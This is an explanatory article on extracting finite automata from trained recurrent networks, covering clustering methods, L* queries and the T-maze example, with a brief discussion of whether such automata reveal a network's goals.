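# Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks, and what they show about goals

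## What are a finite automaton and a recurrent network, and what does extraction mean?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence step by step and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads a sequence step by step, but it has a fixed, finite set of states, and a person can often draw all of it on one page. Automaton extraction means trying to find a finite automaton that behaves like a given trained network. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the practice to Giles and colleagues, who in 1991 and 1992 sorted the hidden states of small networks into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton.

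Researchers have extracted finite automata from recurrent networks that classify strings and from ones that play games or walk through mazes. If a trained network of the second kind reduces to a small automaton, does the automaton reveal a goal that the network pursues, or is it only a compact summary of learned responses? Answering this requires exact definitions of a finite automaton and a recurrent network.

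### Finite automata and Moore machines

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string of symbols from left to right and accepts or rejects it. It consists of a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The automaton's only memory is its current state, and it accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state.

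Take the binary strings that never contain 000. To check such a string one needs to know only how many zeros stand at its current end, and whether three in a row have already gone by. Four states are enough:

| State | What it records | On 0 | On 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z0 | no zero at the end | Z1 | Z0 | accept |
| Z1 | one zero at the end | Z2 | Z0 | accept |
| Z2 | two zeros at the end | D | Z0 | accept |
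| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | reject |

On 01001 the automaton starts in Z0, passes through Z1, Z0, Z1 and Z2, returns to Z0, and accepts. On 10001 it stays in Z0 for the first symbol, then goes through Z1 and Z2 to D, where it remains after the final 1, so it rejects.

A Moore machine is a finite machine in which every state has an output. A DFA is the special case where the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", which are not enough for a system that has to act. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) uses Moore machines to describe networks that play Atari games. Each observation moves the machine to a new state, and that state's output is the action to take.

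### When two states are the same

No two of the four states above can be merged. The textbook definition treats two states as the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that every extraction method ought to respect this definition. D differs from the others immediately because it is the only state that rejects. A single 0 separates Z2 from Z0 and Z1, since it leads to D from Z2 but not from the other two. The input 00 separates Z0 from Z1, since it leads from Z0 to Z2, which accepts, and from Z1 to D.

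For a finite machine, checking whether two states behave the same in all futures takes a finite number of steps. Sapienza University of Rome's *Automata minimization*, a set of lecture slides, defines two states of a Moore machine as distinguishable if their outputs differ, or if some input leads from them to distinguishable states. To apply this test, one marks the pairs of states with different outputs, then works backwards through the table, marking pairs that lead to marked pairs until there are no new ones. One then merges the states in each unmarked pair.

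The definition also explains why there is only one minimal machine (the machine with the fewest states) for a fully specified behaviour, meaning one that gives every possible string a definite output. Two strings belong to the same class if they lead to the same output after every continuation, including the empty one. Each class is a state of the minimal machine. The classes also determine the transitions, because adding the same symbol to two strings in one class produces two strings that again share a class.

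Any other machine with the same behaviour must send strings from different classes to different states, because its state determines how it responds to any further input. It therefore has at least as many states as there are classes, and if it has exactly as many, it is the same machine with its states renamed. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, which also establishes that a finite machine exists exactly when the number of classes is finite. The original theorem is about DFAs, but the argument also works for Moore machines.

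The minimal machine therefore depends only on a device's behaviour, not on how the device works. A neural network, a lookup table and a handwritten program all have the same minimal machine if they give the same outputs on every string.

### The recurrent network as a machine with too many states

A recurrent network follows the same scheme with vectors in place of states. At each step it computes

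h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)),

where h(t) is the hidden state after t inputs, x(t+1) is the next input, and g is the update function, whose weights come from training. A readout f turns the hidden state into an output, y(t) = f(h(t)), which may be a verdict on a string or an action. Symbols from a finite alphabet enter as vectors, usually with a 1 in the position that belongs to the symbol and zeros elsewhere. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a recurrent network by an update layer, an output layer and an initial hidden state, and remarks that it can help to view the result as an infinite automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, say much the same of trained networks that accept or reject strings.

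A toy network whose hidden state is a single number can have infinitely many possible states and still be equivalent to a two-state automaton. Let the inputs be 0 and 1, let h(0) = 0, and let h(t+1) = h(t)/2 + x(t+1)/2, where x(t) is the input at step t. The readout accepts when h is at least one half. On the string 101, h takes the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Longer strings keep producing new values, and the binary digits of h record the whole string in reverse. But the network accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, so its minimal automaton has only two states, "the last symbol was 1" and "it was not". The other information in h never affects the output.

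If two strings leave a network with the same hidden vector, its outputs will agree from then on, but its outputs may also agree when the vectors differ. Several hidden vectors can therefore correspond to one automaton state. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network of 100 units on parity, the task of reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd. The automaton they extracted from its hidden vectors had far more than the two states the task needs, but exactly two remained after they merged the equivalent states.

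### The T-maze machine

The running example is the T-maze, a memory test for recurrent networks that goes back to Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). A walker, or agent, starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor and sees a cue that shows which arm holds a reward. The cue then disappears, and the walker has to remember it until it reaches the junction. The task is still in use. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes it, and *MATE* (2026) distinguishes a passive version, with the cue at the start, from an active one in which the walker must first step back to look for the cue. The example here is the passive version.

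Call the cue a if the reward is on the left and b if it is on the right. Neutral corridor inputs c follow, and then a junction input j. A Moore machine with five states solves the maze:

| State | Output | On a | On b | On c | On j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | forward | Left remembered | Right remembered | | |
| Left remembered | forward | | | Left remembered | Turn left |
| Right remembered | forward | | | Right remembered | Turn right |
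| Turn left | turn left | | | | |
| Turn right | turn right | | | | |

On the inputs a, c, c, j the machine goes forward three times and then turns left. With b in place of a it turns right. (The output of Start comes before any input, and nothing in the maze depends on it.)

The blanks are transitions that never occur when this machine walks the maze, because no corridor input comes before the cue, no second cue appears, and the episode ends with the turn. The uniqueness result above holds only for fully specified behaviour, so it does not apply here. Start and Left remembered have the same output, and no column has an entry for both, so they can be merged to give a four-state machine. Start can instead be merged with Right remembered. Both smaller machines do as well in the maze as the original, so the maze gives no reason to prefer either, but if they receive c and then j with no cue,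 one turns left and the other turns right. Designers of electrical circuits knew of this problem early, and Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) has a section on blank entries and the uniqueness of the reduced machine.

All five states are necessary if the blanks are filled in certain ways, for instance if a junction without a cue leaves the machine in Start, still going forward. A network responds to such inputs in some definite way, but we can't learn how by observing it only in the maze.

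### Policy, reward and hidden situations

The maze is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which the true situation is hidden and the agent must infer it from observations. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines the T-maze this way. A situation consists of the agent's position and the side the treasure is on. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 situations before the final turn. The agent receives only four different observations, which correspond to a, b, c and j. The definition also specifies how likely each starting situation is (here, one half each), how actions change the situation, what reward follows, and how much later rewards count.

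A policy is a function that maps a system's history, meaning all its observations and actions so far, to its next action. The T-maze machine is a compressed policy because it replaces the history with one of five states. A policy needs some memory to choose the correct side of the T-maze reliably, because the junction looks the same whichever side the treasure is on. A policy that uses only the current observation can be right at most half the time.

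A reward function scores situations or actions, and researchers use it to express a goal formally. In Lambrechts and colleagues' version of the maze, finding the treasure earns 4, bumping into a wall or entering the wrong arm earns −0.1, and every other step earns 0. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98, so the best possible total in a corridor of length 50 is 4 × 0.98^50, or about 1.46. These numbers are part of the maze and the training procedure and do not appear in the machine's table.

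### What extraction takes in and gives out

Extraction builds a finite machine, with states, transitions and outputs, from a trained network, an alphabet of input symbols and, for many methods, a set of sequences on which to run the network. Some methods group the network's hidden states, while others treat the network as a black box and learn from its outputs on chosen strings. The machine can be a DFA, a Moore machine or another kind of automaton. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) mentions weighted and probabilistic automata among the targets that others have tried. Its own method extracts automata that can read an infinite alphabet, such as the set of vectors of real numbers.

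Koul and colleagues run a discretised version of the network in its environment and record each state, the observation that came next, the state that followed and the action. They build the transition table from only the transitions in this record, then shrink it with a standard minimisation. The table therefore has blanks for input sequences that the game never produced.

Three questions about the finished machine are easy to run together.

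The usual measure of how well an extracted automaton matches a network is fidelity, which is how often the two give the same output. Fidelity doesn't measure correctness, so an automaton that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity. No general test can determine whether the two always agree. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a simple and common type, whether the network accepts any string at all. A network that accepts no strings matches a one-state automaton that rejects everything, so no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether they match even that automaton.

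High fidelity doesn't show that the machine's states correspond to something inside the network, as the toy network with its two-state machine suggests. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated how much information the hidden states of networks trained on the T-maze carry about the agent's true situation. In the corridor of length 50, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67 bits for 102 equally likely situations. The cue accounts for one bit, and nearly all the rest must concern position, which the T-maze machine ignores except for noticing the junction. The networks probably carry this extra information because they were trained to predict discounted future reward, which depends on the distance still to go even where the best action does not.

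The T-maze machine can be described as seeking the rewarded arm, or as turning left at j after a and right at j after b. Both descriptions predict the same move at every step the maze allows. Even a perfect match between the automaton and the network, in outputs and internal states, would not by itself be a reason to prefer one description, partly because "having a goal" can mean two things. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if it acts in ways that a goal predicts well, but to be mechanistically goal-directed it must contain a represented goal and a process that uses that goal to choose actions.

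## How does grouping a network's hidden states give an automaton?

Psychologists introduced the idea of grouping a network's hidden states, known as state clustering. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. Each of the five letters occurs at two places in the grammar with different successors, so the current letter alone isn't enough to predict the next one. After training on 60,000 strings, the network was tested on 70,000 random ones, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected the rest.

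The researchers then grouped the network's hidden vectors by similarity, and the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, whichever letter the network had just read. Each group contained smaller groups, which depended on the path the string had taken to the node. But networks with more hidden units than the task needed could pass the same tests without forming clear groups for the nodes. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that hidden states match the nodes only when units are very scarce.

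Giles, Miller and colleagues turned such groups into complete automata in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991). A program generated a random language whose minimal DFA had ten states, and the researchers trained four networks on 1,000 labelled strings without knowing the DFA. Three of the networks learned the training strings, and two of these yielded the same ten-state machine, which was the language's minimal DFA. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 test strings, usually under 1%, while the extracted machine made no errors. Watrous and Kuhn demonstrated another extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991).

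All this work assumes that a network trained on such a language groups its hidden states by automaton state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) calls this the clustering hypothesis. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* disputed what the groups show, and Casey proved in 1996 that the groups must exist under certain conditions.

### The grid method

Omlin and Giles describe the full procedure in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Their networks have n hidden units, each with a value between 0 and 1.

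1. Cut the range of every unit into q equal intervals. This divides the space of hidden states into q^n cells.
2. Put the network in its initial hidden state. The cell that contains this vector is the start state of the automaton.
3. Feed the network each symbol of the alphabet from there and note which cell the next hidden vector falls in. A new cell becomes a new state. If the cell is already known, add only the transition.
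4. Do the same for each new state, in the order of discovery, until no new cells turn up. If several vectors fall in one cell, continue only from the one that got there first.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the network accepts at the vector that represents it.
6. Minimise the result.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to recognize the binary strings that never contain 000, and it accepts when its first unit is at least 0.5. The search might reach the following vectors, invented for illustration. Cell (3, 1) means the third interval of the first unit and the first interval of the second.

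| String read | Hidden vector | Cell if q = 3 | Cell if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | (0.90, 0.10) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 0 | (0.80, 0.40) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (0.92, 0.08) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 00 | (0.60, 0.80) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 01 | (0.88, 0.12) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 000 | (0.10, 0.90) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 001 | (0.86, 0.14) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 0000 | (0.08, 0.92) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
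| 0001 | (0.12, 0.88) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |

With q = 3 the search starts in cell (3, 1). Successive 0s lead to (3, 2), (2, 3) and then (1, 3). Before the network reaches (1, 3), a 1 always leads back to (3, 1). Both symbols keep the network in (1, 3), so the search ends after visiting four of the nine cells. These four cells correspond, in that order, to the states Z0, Z1, Z2 and D of the minimal machine, so the extracted automaton is already minimal.

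With q = 2, the vectors for the empty string, for 0 and for 1 all lie in cell (2, 1). Both symbols therefore lead from the start state back to itself, and the search stops. This gives a one-state machine that accepts every string, although the network rejects 000.

A finer grid avoids this error, but the number of cells grows very fast. With q = 2, a network of 8 units has 256 cells and one of 50 units has about 10^15. With q = 3, even 8 units give 6,561. The method works on small networks because the search visits only the cells that the network's hidden states reach. But if a group of similar vectors straddles the midpoint in 10 of the 50 units, it can spread over as many as 1,024 cells, each of which becomes a state. Weiss and colleagues point out that Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden values, while modern ones can have hundreds or thousands.

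Omlin and Giles choose q by starting at 2 and raising it until the extracted machine classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on networks of eight units that had learned a random ten-state language from 1,000 strings. On random strings 1,000 symbols long, the selected machines were wrong 0.02% of the time. Machines from finer grids that also fitted the training strings were wrong 4.41% of the time, and the networks themselves 4.59%. When the networks were trained on only 50 strings, the selected machines did badly too, with an error of about 42%, so extraction can't recover a language that the network has not learned.

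Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the language, so a machine that is more accurate than its network is a success for them. It is less good as a description of the network. If the machine is almost always right and the network is wrong on 4.59% of the long strings, the two must disagree on nearly 4.59% of them. The rule for choosing q contributes to this disagreement because it compares the machine with the training labels and never with the network's outputs on other strings.

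### How many clusters?

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, chooses regions based on where the hidden vectors lie, whereas a grid's cells are fixed in advance. Researchers run the network on many strings, record the hidden vectors and choose a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

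On the nine vectors in the table, the best grouping with k = 4 is Z0, Z1, Z2 and D. With k = 3, the best grouping merges Z0 and Z1 into one group, M, because they lie closest to each other. A 1 leads from any vector in M back into M, but a 0 can lead to either M or Z2. From the vector for the empty string, a 0 leads to the vector for 0, which is still in M, and another 0 leads from there to Z2. A DFA allows only one next state for each state and symbol, so these three groups can't be its states.

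Either choice gives a wrong machine. If 0 leads from M back to M, the machine never leaves M and accepts everything. If 0 leads to Z2, a second 0 leads to D, and the machine rejects every string that contains 00. A common solution is to take the more frequent transition. In random strings the network is in Z0 about twice as often as in Z1, so this rule gives the machine that accepts everything. Minimisation can't repair the mistake because it can merge states but not split them.

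Too many clusters do less harm than too few. If k-means splits Z0 into two groups, both still accept, go to Z1 on a 0 and return to one of the two groups on a 1. Minimisation merges them because they are equivalent. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used k-means on small networks trained on this language and others. They got more reliable results with a large k, such as 20, than with a small one, and minimisation then reduced their machines to the correct size.

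With a large k, however, each cluster contains fewer vectors, so some transitions may never occur in the record and stay blank. One wrong transition can also make two equivalent clusters look different, and minimisation then keeps both. For the random ten-state language of Giles and colleagues, most settings of q gave machines that still had more than 100 states after minimisation.

In 1998, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues tried several values of k on natural language in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They took 106 sentences from a primary school reader, replaced the words with ten categories such as noun and verb, and trained a network with nine hidden units to predict the next category. The network was right 69% of the time. They then extracted automata from it, choosing the most frequent transition where there was an ambiguity. An automaton with 6 states was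 right 43% of the time, one with 8 states 54%, one with 18 states 60% and one with 22 states 59%.

The 8-state machine fits in a readable diagram, but the 18-state machine has 62 transitions. A simple table that predicts each category from the previous two scored 62% with only 42 rules. So the largest automata were not very readable and did no better than ordinary text statistics, and all of the automata lost a good part of what the network could do.

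No value of k helps if the distance between vectors is a poor guide to which differences matter. Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings of at most eight letters from their grammar, so the possible next letters depended on how long the string already was. The network learned to use small differences between hidden vectors that belonged to the same node of the grammar. An automaton extracted by treating these differences as noise would lack the length limit.

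The T-maze could cause the opposite problem, because the hidden states of Lambrechts and colleagues' networks encoded position as well as the cue. If position moves the hidden vector further than the cue does, k-means with a small k will divide the corridor into stretches and put "left remembered" and "right remembered" in the same group. The automaton would then track position, which the T-maze machine does not need, and lose the cue, which is all that machine has to remember.

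### Refining the groups during extraction

Weiss and colleagues criticise the grid and k-means for fixing the partition before extraction begins. These methods cannot divide a region that proves too coarse, so researchers usually run them several times with different settings and choose the best machine. The CrySSMEx algorithm (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) starts with a single region and changes the partition as it runs. In 2007, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici adapted it to produce Moore machines (*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*).

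CrySSMEx works from a record of the network's hidden states, inputs and outputs. It starts by grouping all the hidden vectors into one state of the automaton. It then counts how often each output occurs in each state and how often each input leads from one state to another. If vectors in one state have different outputs, it splits the state to separate them. If the outputs agree but an input leads to more than one state, it splits the state according to where that input leads. It then merges states that no recorded sequence of inputs can distinguish, and repeats the cycle until every transition and output is certain. In the example above, it would split M, because a 0 leads from M to two states.

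Jacobsson and colleagues applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. A grid with q = 2 would have had about 10^301 cells. The first round of CrySSMEx gave a machine with five states, one for each kind of word that the network predicted. In this machine the input "that" led sometimes to a singular verb and sometimes to a plural one, because the states did not record whether the noun was "boy" or "boys". The second round gave seven states, which separated "boy" and "man" from "boys" and "men" and removed the ambiguity after "that".

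The splits follow differences in what the network does next, so two vectors can share a state even if they are far apart. Merging is less reliable because the record has gaps, like the blanks in the T-maze machine's table. In that table, Start can merge with either Left remembered or Right remembered, but those two can't merge with each other. Jacobsson and colleagues merged whole chains of compatible states even when the two ends were incompatible, and this worked in their experiments. In the T-maze, it would merge all three states and lose the cue, so the next round would have to split them again. Weiss and colleagues also refine a partition step by step, but they use it to check an automaton learned by querying the network.

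### Networks built to form clusters

The groups in a trained network may merge when it reads strings longer than those it was trained on. Zeng and colleagues trained a network on 100 strings of up to 15 symbols from the "no 000" language, and its hidden vectors formed well-separated groups. When they tested it on strings of up to 50 symbols, the groups spread towards each other and eventually merged. The same happened in 14 of the 15 networks they had trained successfully. An automaton extracted from short strings therefore described these networks only for short strings.

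To fix this, they rounded each hidden unit's value at every step, to 0.8 if it was at least 0.5 and to 0.2 otherwise, and fed the rounded values into the next step. This keeps the states from drifting, however long the string. A network with n such units has at most 2^n hidden states, so it is itself a finite automaton, and one can read off its transition table without clustering. On "no 000", the network used six states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four.

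Rounding makes training harder. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how the error changes with that weight, but a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded values the same. Zeng and colleagues instead used the slope of the smooth function from before the rounding, and training took about 30% longer on average. They also tried training an ordinary network and rounding its states afterwards. In one example, this reduced the share of training strings it classified correctly from 100% to 85%, because the network had not learned to work with rounded states.

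Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, made the clustering gradual in 1994. They assumed that each hidden vector h is one of a finite set of true states c_1, …, c_T plus some noise. The probability that h came from state i is

p(i | h) = w_i N_i(h) / Σ_j w_j N_j(h),

where w_i is how common state i is and N_i is a bell-shaped density centred on c_i. At each step the network replaces h with the weighted average Σ_i p(i | h) c_i and continues from there.

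Early in training the bells are wide and the average mixes several states, so the error changes smoothly with the weights. As the error falls, the bells narrow until the average is almost equal to one of the c_i. Training adjusts the weights w_i and the centres c_i along with the rest of the network. A penalty on evenly spread w_i removes states the network doesn't need. One still has to choose T, but it only needs to be large enough. If it is too small, the training error doesn't reach zero, and one starts again with a larger T.

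Das and Mozer compared this design with an ordinary network, with rounding during training, and with clustering after training. They tested each approach on seven small languages that had become a standard test, including "no 000", using 3,000 new strings per language. Their design made fewer errors than the others. The state-regularised networks that Wang and Niepert introduced in 2019 work similarly. At each step, the network compares its new hidden vector with a fixed number of learned centres and moves to a weighted average of them. A temperature setting controls how close this average is to a single centre.

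### Transducers from altered networks

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) applies clustering to real data in many languages. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes an output string as it reads an input string, for example turning "run" into "runs". The researchers first align the two strings so that each input symbol has its own piece of output. They then train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece from the hidden state and the next input symbol. This gives every hidden state along the string its own training signal, whereas a network that only accepts or rejects strings gets one signal per string.

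They also add a penalty on the spectral norm of the network's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A small norm tends to keep nearby hidden states close together, which should counteract the kind of drift that Zeng and colleagues saw. After training, they group the hidden states with k-means. A classifier splits a group when the same input symbol leads from it to two or more destinations, or produces two or more outputs, that each occur often. They drop rare conflicting transitions and finally minimise the automaton.

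For inflecting words, the transducers nearly always beat older algorithms that learn directly from examples. They were as accurate as transducers handwritten by linguistics students in Cebuano (86.5%) and Tajik (93.8%), but in Ingrian they reached only 43.8%, against 92.9% for the handwritten one. They were less accurate at turning spelling into pronunciation, scoring between 6% and 60%. One reason is that the network reads from left to right, so at the "c" of "cat" or "cent" it hasn't yet read the vowel that determines the sound.

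The extracted machines were also large. The Cebuano transducer had 280 states, while the handwritten one had 30 and was just as accurate. It is unclear whether the new training task was responsible for the good results. On a handful of datasets, networks trained on two other tasks, one of them telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, gave transducers of similar quality, and no task was consistently best.

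In this work, the network is a tool for making a transducer, and the scores measure how often the transducer's output is correct. If a researcher wants to understand an existing network, training a new one with rounded states or a spectral penalty may not help, because the extracted machine describes the new network and the original may have solved the task differently. The finite states also result partly from the designer's choices, so finding them is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce them. As a compromise, Koul and colleagues add quantised layers to networks that have already learned to play Atari games.

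## How does questioning a network give an automaton?

Researchers can also build an automaton from a network's outputs, without changing the network or grouping its hidden states. The usual method is L*, from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* learns regular languages, which are those that a DFA can recognise exactly. It needs a teacher to answer two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query proposes a complete DFA and asks whether it classifies every string correctly. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

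### A full run of L*

Suppose the language is again the binary strings that never contain 000. L* keeps a table with strings as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry records whether the row's string, followed by the column's suffix, is in the language. If two strings have different rows, some suffix distinguishes them, so they must lead to different states. This is the Myhill–Nerode test with a short list of suffixes instead of all of them. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the columns as defining an approximation of the Myhill–Nerode classes.

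At first the only column is the empty suffix. L* fills in a row for the empty string, then rows for 0 and 1 to show where each symbol leads. All three strings are in the language, so their rows are identical. The first DFA therefore has one state, which both symbols lead back to, and it accepts every string.

L* puts this DFA to the teacher, which rejects it and supplies the counterexample 000. L* then adds the suffixes 0, 00 and 000 as columns. The row for 0 now differs from the row for the empty string, so 0 becomes a second state, and L* needs rows for 00 and 01. The row for 00 is also new, and so is the row for 000. After that no new rows appear:

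| String | No suffix | 0 | 00 | 000 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept | reject | Z0 |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | reject | Z1 |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | reject | Z2 |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | reject | D |
| 1, 01, 001 | accept | accept | accept | reject | Z0 |
| 0000, 0001 | reject | reject | reject | reject | D |

The transitions follow from the table. For example, 00 stands for Z2, and the row for 001 matches the row for Z0, so a 1 leads from Z2 to Z0. The result is the four-state minimal machine, which the teacher accepts. The run took membership queries on 24 different strings and two equivalence queries.

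Versions of L* differ in how they use a counterexample. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives a version that uses binary search to find a single useful suffix. It first finds the suffix 00 from the counterexample 000. This suffix separates the empty string from 0, but the resulting two-state machine still accepts every string. The algorithm then finds the suffix 0 from the same counterexample, and the third equivalence query succeeds.

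### What L* guarantees

If the language is regular and the teacher's answers are all true, L* ends with the minimal DFA. The proof in the University of Oxford notes uses the fact that two strings that reach the same state of the minimal DFA have the same row. If that DFA has m states, the table therefore never has more than m distinct rows. Every counterexample adds at least one new distinct row, so L* needs at most m equivalence queries. With k symbols and counterexamples of length at most n, it needs at most m²(1 + k) + m log n membership queries, which is about 54 for "no 000".

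L* needs both kinds of query to be efficient. Membership queries alone can't identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes). Equivalence queries alone would eventually identify it, because the learner could try every possible DFA in order. But Angluin proved that neither kind alone is enough for learning in polynomial time, as Fisman (2018) recounts in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*. L* also benefits from choosing which strings to ask about. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA for a fixed list of labelled examples is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every such list is unlikely.

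### Putting a network in the teacher's place

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, and Bollig's result shows that no algorithm can answer them correctly for all recurrent networks. The network's language may also not be regular, in which case no DFA can match it exactly and L* keeps adding states until someone stops it.

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to compare the network with the DFA on many random strings. This can give a statistical guarantee, but it works badly when disagreements are rare. One example is a network that accepts strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Long random strings are almost never balanced, so a DFA that rejects nearly everything will agree with the network on nearly all of them.

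Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to guide the search for disagreements. They divide the hidden states into regions and explore them as in the grid method, which gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the DFA from L*. If the two disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong.

The comparison starts with all hidden states in a single region. It feeds the same strings to the network and the DFA, shortest first, and records which DFA state goes with each region. Two kinds of conflict can arise.

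- **Classification conflict.** The network and the DFA give different verdicts on the string just read. This string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the DFA.
- **Clustering conflict.** Two strings u and v lead to the same region but to different DFA states. L* only proposes minimal DFAs, so there must be a suffix s that the DFA accepts from one of these states and rejects from the other. The program runs the network on us and vs. If the network contradicts the DFA on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees with the DFA on both, it must treat u and v differently, so the region is too coarse and the program splits it.

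A support vector machine makes the split. This standard classifier finds the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of points, and the boundary can be curved. Here one set is the hidden vector for v, and the other is the vectors that reached the region before it. Each split adds only one region, however many units the network has. The comparison then starts again with the new regions.

For example, with the network from the previous section that learned "no 000", the accept-everything DFA and the single region agree at first, because the network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, and there are no further regions to explore. The extraction would then end with the wrong machine. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. If the rejected string is 000, L* constructs the four-state DFA.

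In the next comparison, the empty string and 0 lead to the same region, but the DFA is in Z0 after the empty string and in Z1 after 0. The suffix 00 distinguishes these states. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the DFA does, so the program splits the region between the vectors (0.90, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.40). The program keeps splitting regions until a comparison ends without a conflict. In their experiments, Weiss and colleagues made the first split much finer by cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differed most. This gives up to 1,024 regions and makes the extraction less likely to stop too early.

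Every counterexample comes from an actual run of the network, so the final DFA has separate states only where the network treats strings differently. The network's minimal automaton, if it has a finite one, must therefore have at least as many states. Clustering doesn't guarantee this. The DFA may still have too few states, because the two automata can agree with each other while both are wrong about the network on the same strings.

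### How well the method worked

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network in which learned gates control what the hidden state retains. Every network correctly classified all its training strings and at least 99.9% of a further set. The first test used the Tomita grammars, the seven small languages on which Das and Mozer had compared their designs. For each language, the method extracted the correct DFA from one GRU in under 2 seconds.

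They then generated random minimal DFAs with ten states and three symbols and trained nine GRUs on them, with layers of 50, 100 or 500 units. With a 30-second limit, the extraction produced DFAs that agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the nine DFAs had 10 or 11 states and the other had 155. Across a larger set of 54 networks, which included LSTMs and smaller languages, 36 extractions recovered the exact DFA used to produce the training data. The comparison failed for one LSTM, where the method accepted a two-state DFA for a five-state language. This lowered the average agreement for its group of three networks to about 93%.

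On the same networks, the grid method with two intervals per unit did not finish in 1,000 seconds. The incomplete automata it produced often had over 60,000 states and covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000, though they were often over 99% accurate on the strings they did cover. Weiss and colleagues note that this accuracy may mean little, because with at least 2^50 cells, nearly every hidden vector could have had its own cell.

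Balanced parentheses were a harder test because no DFA can recognise them to unlimited depth. A GRU and an LSTM learned the language from about 44,700 examples nested up to 11 deep, with 26 letters allowed anywhere in the strings. Each DFA from L* was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one level. In 400 seconds the method reached depth 8 for both networks. With random sampling in place of the comparison, L* reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. On the training strings, the DFAs from the comparison method agreed with their networks 99.98% of the time. Those from random sampling agreed 87.12% of the time for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM.

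The GRU had made no mistakes on its training set, but one of the last counterexamples it gave was an unbalanced string that it accepted. The next DFA no longer quite matched the language of balanced parentheses.

### Strings that training never covered

Such errors were common. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method didn't produce a usable automaton. After about three minutes, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. The comparison found another counterexample within seconds, but L* ran out of time while using it to improve the DFA. When a network had not learned the intended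 language, the method typically found several mistakes quickly, built a large DFA and timed out.

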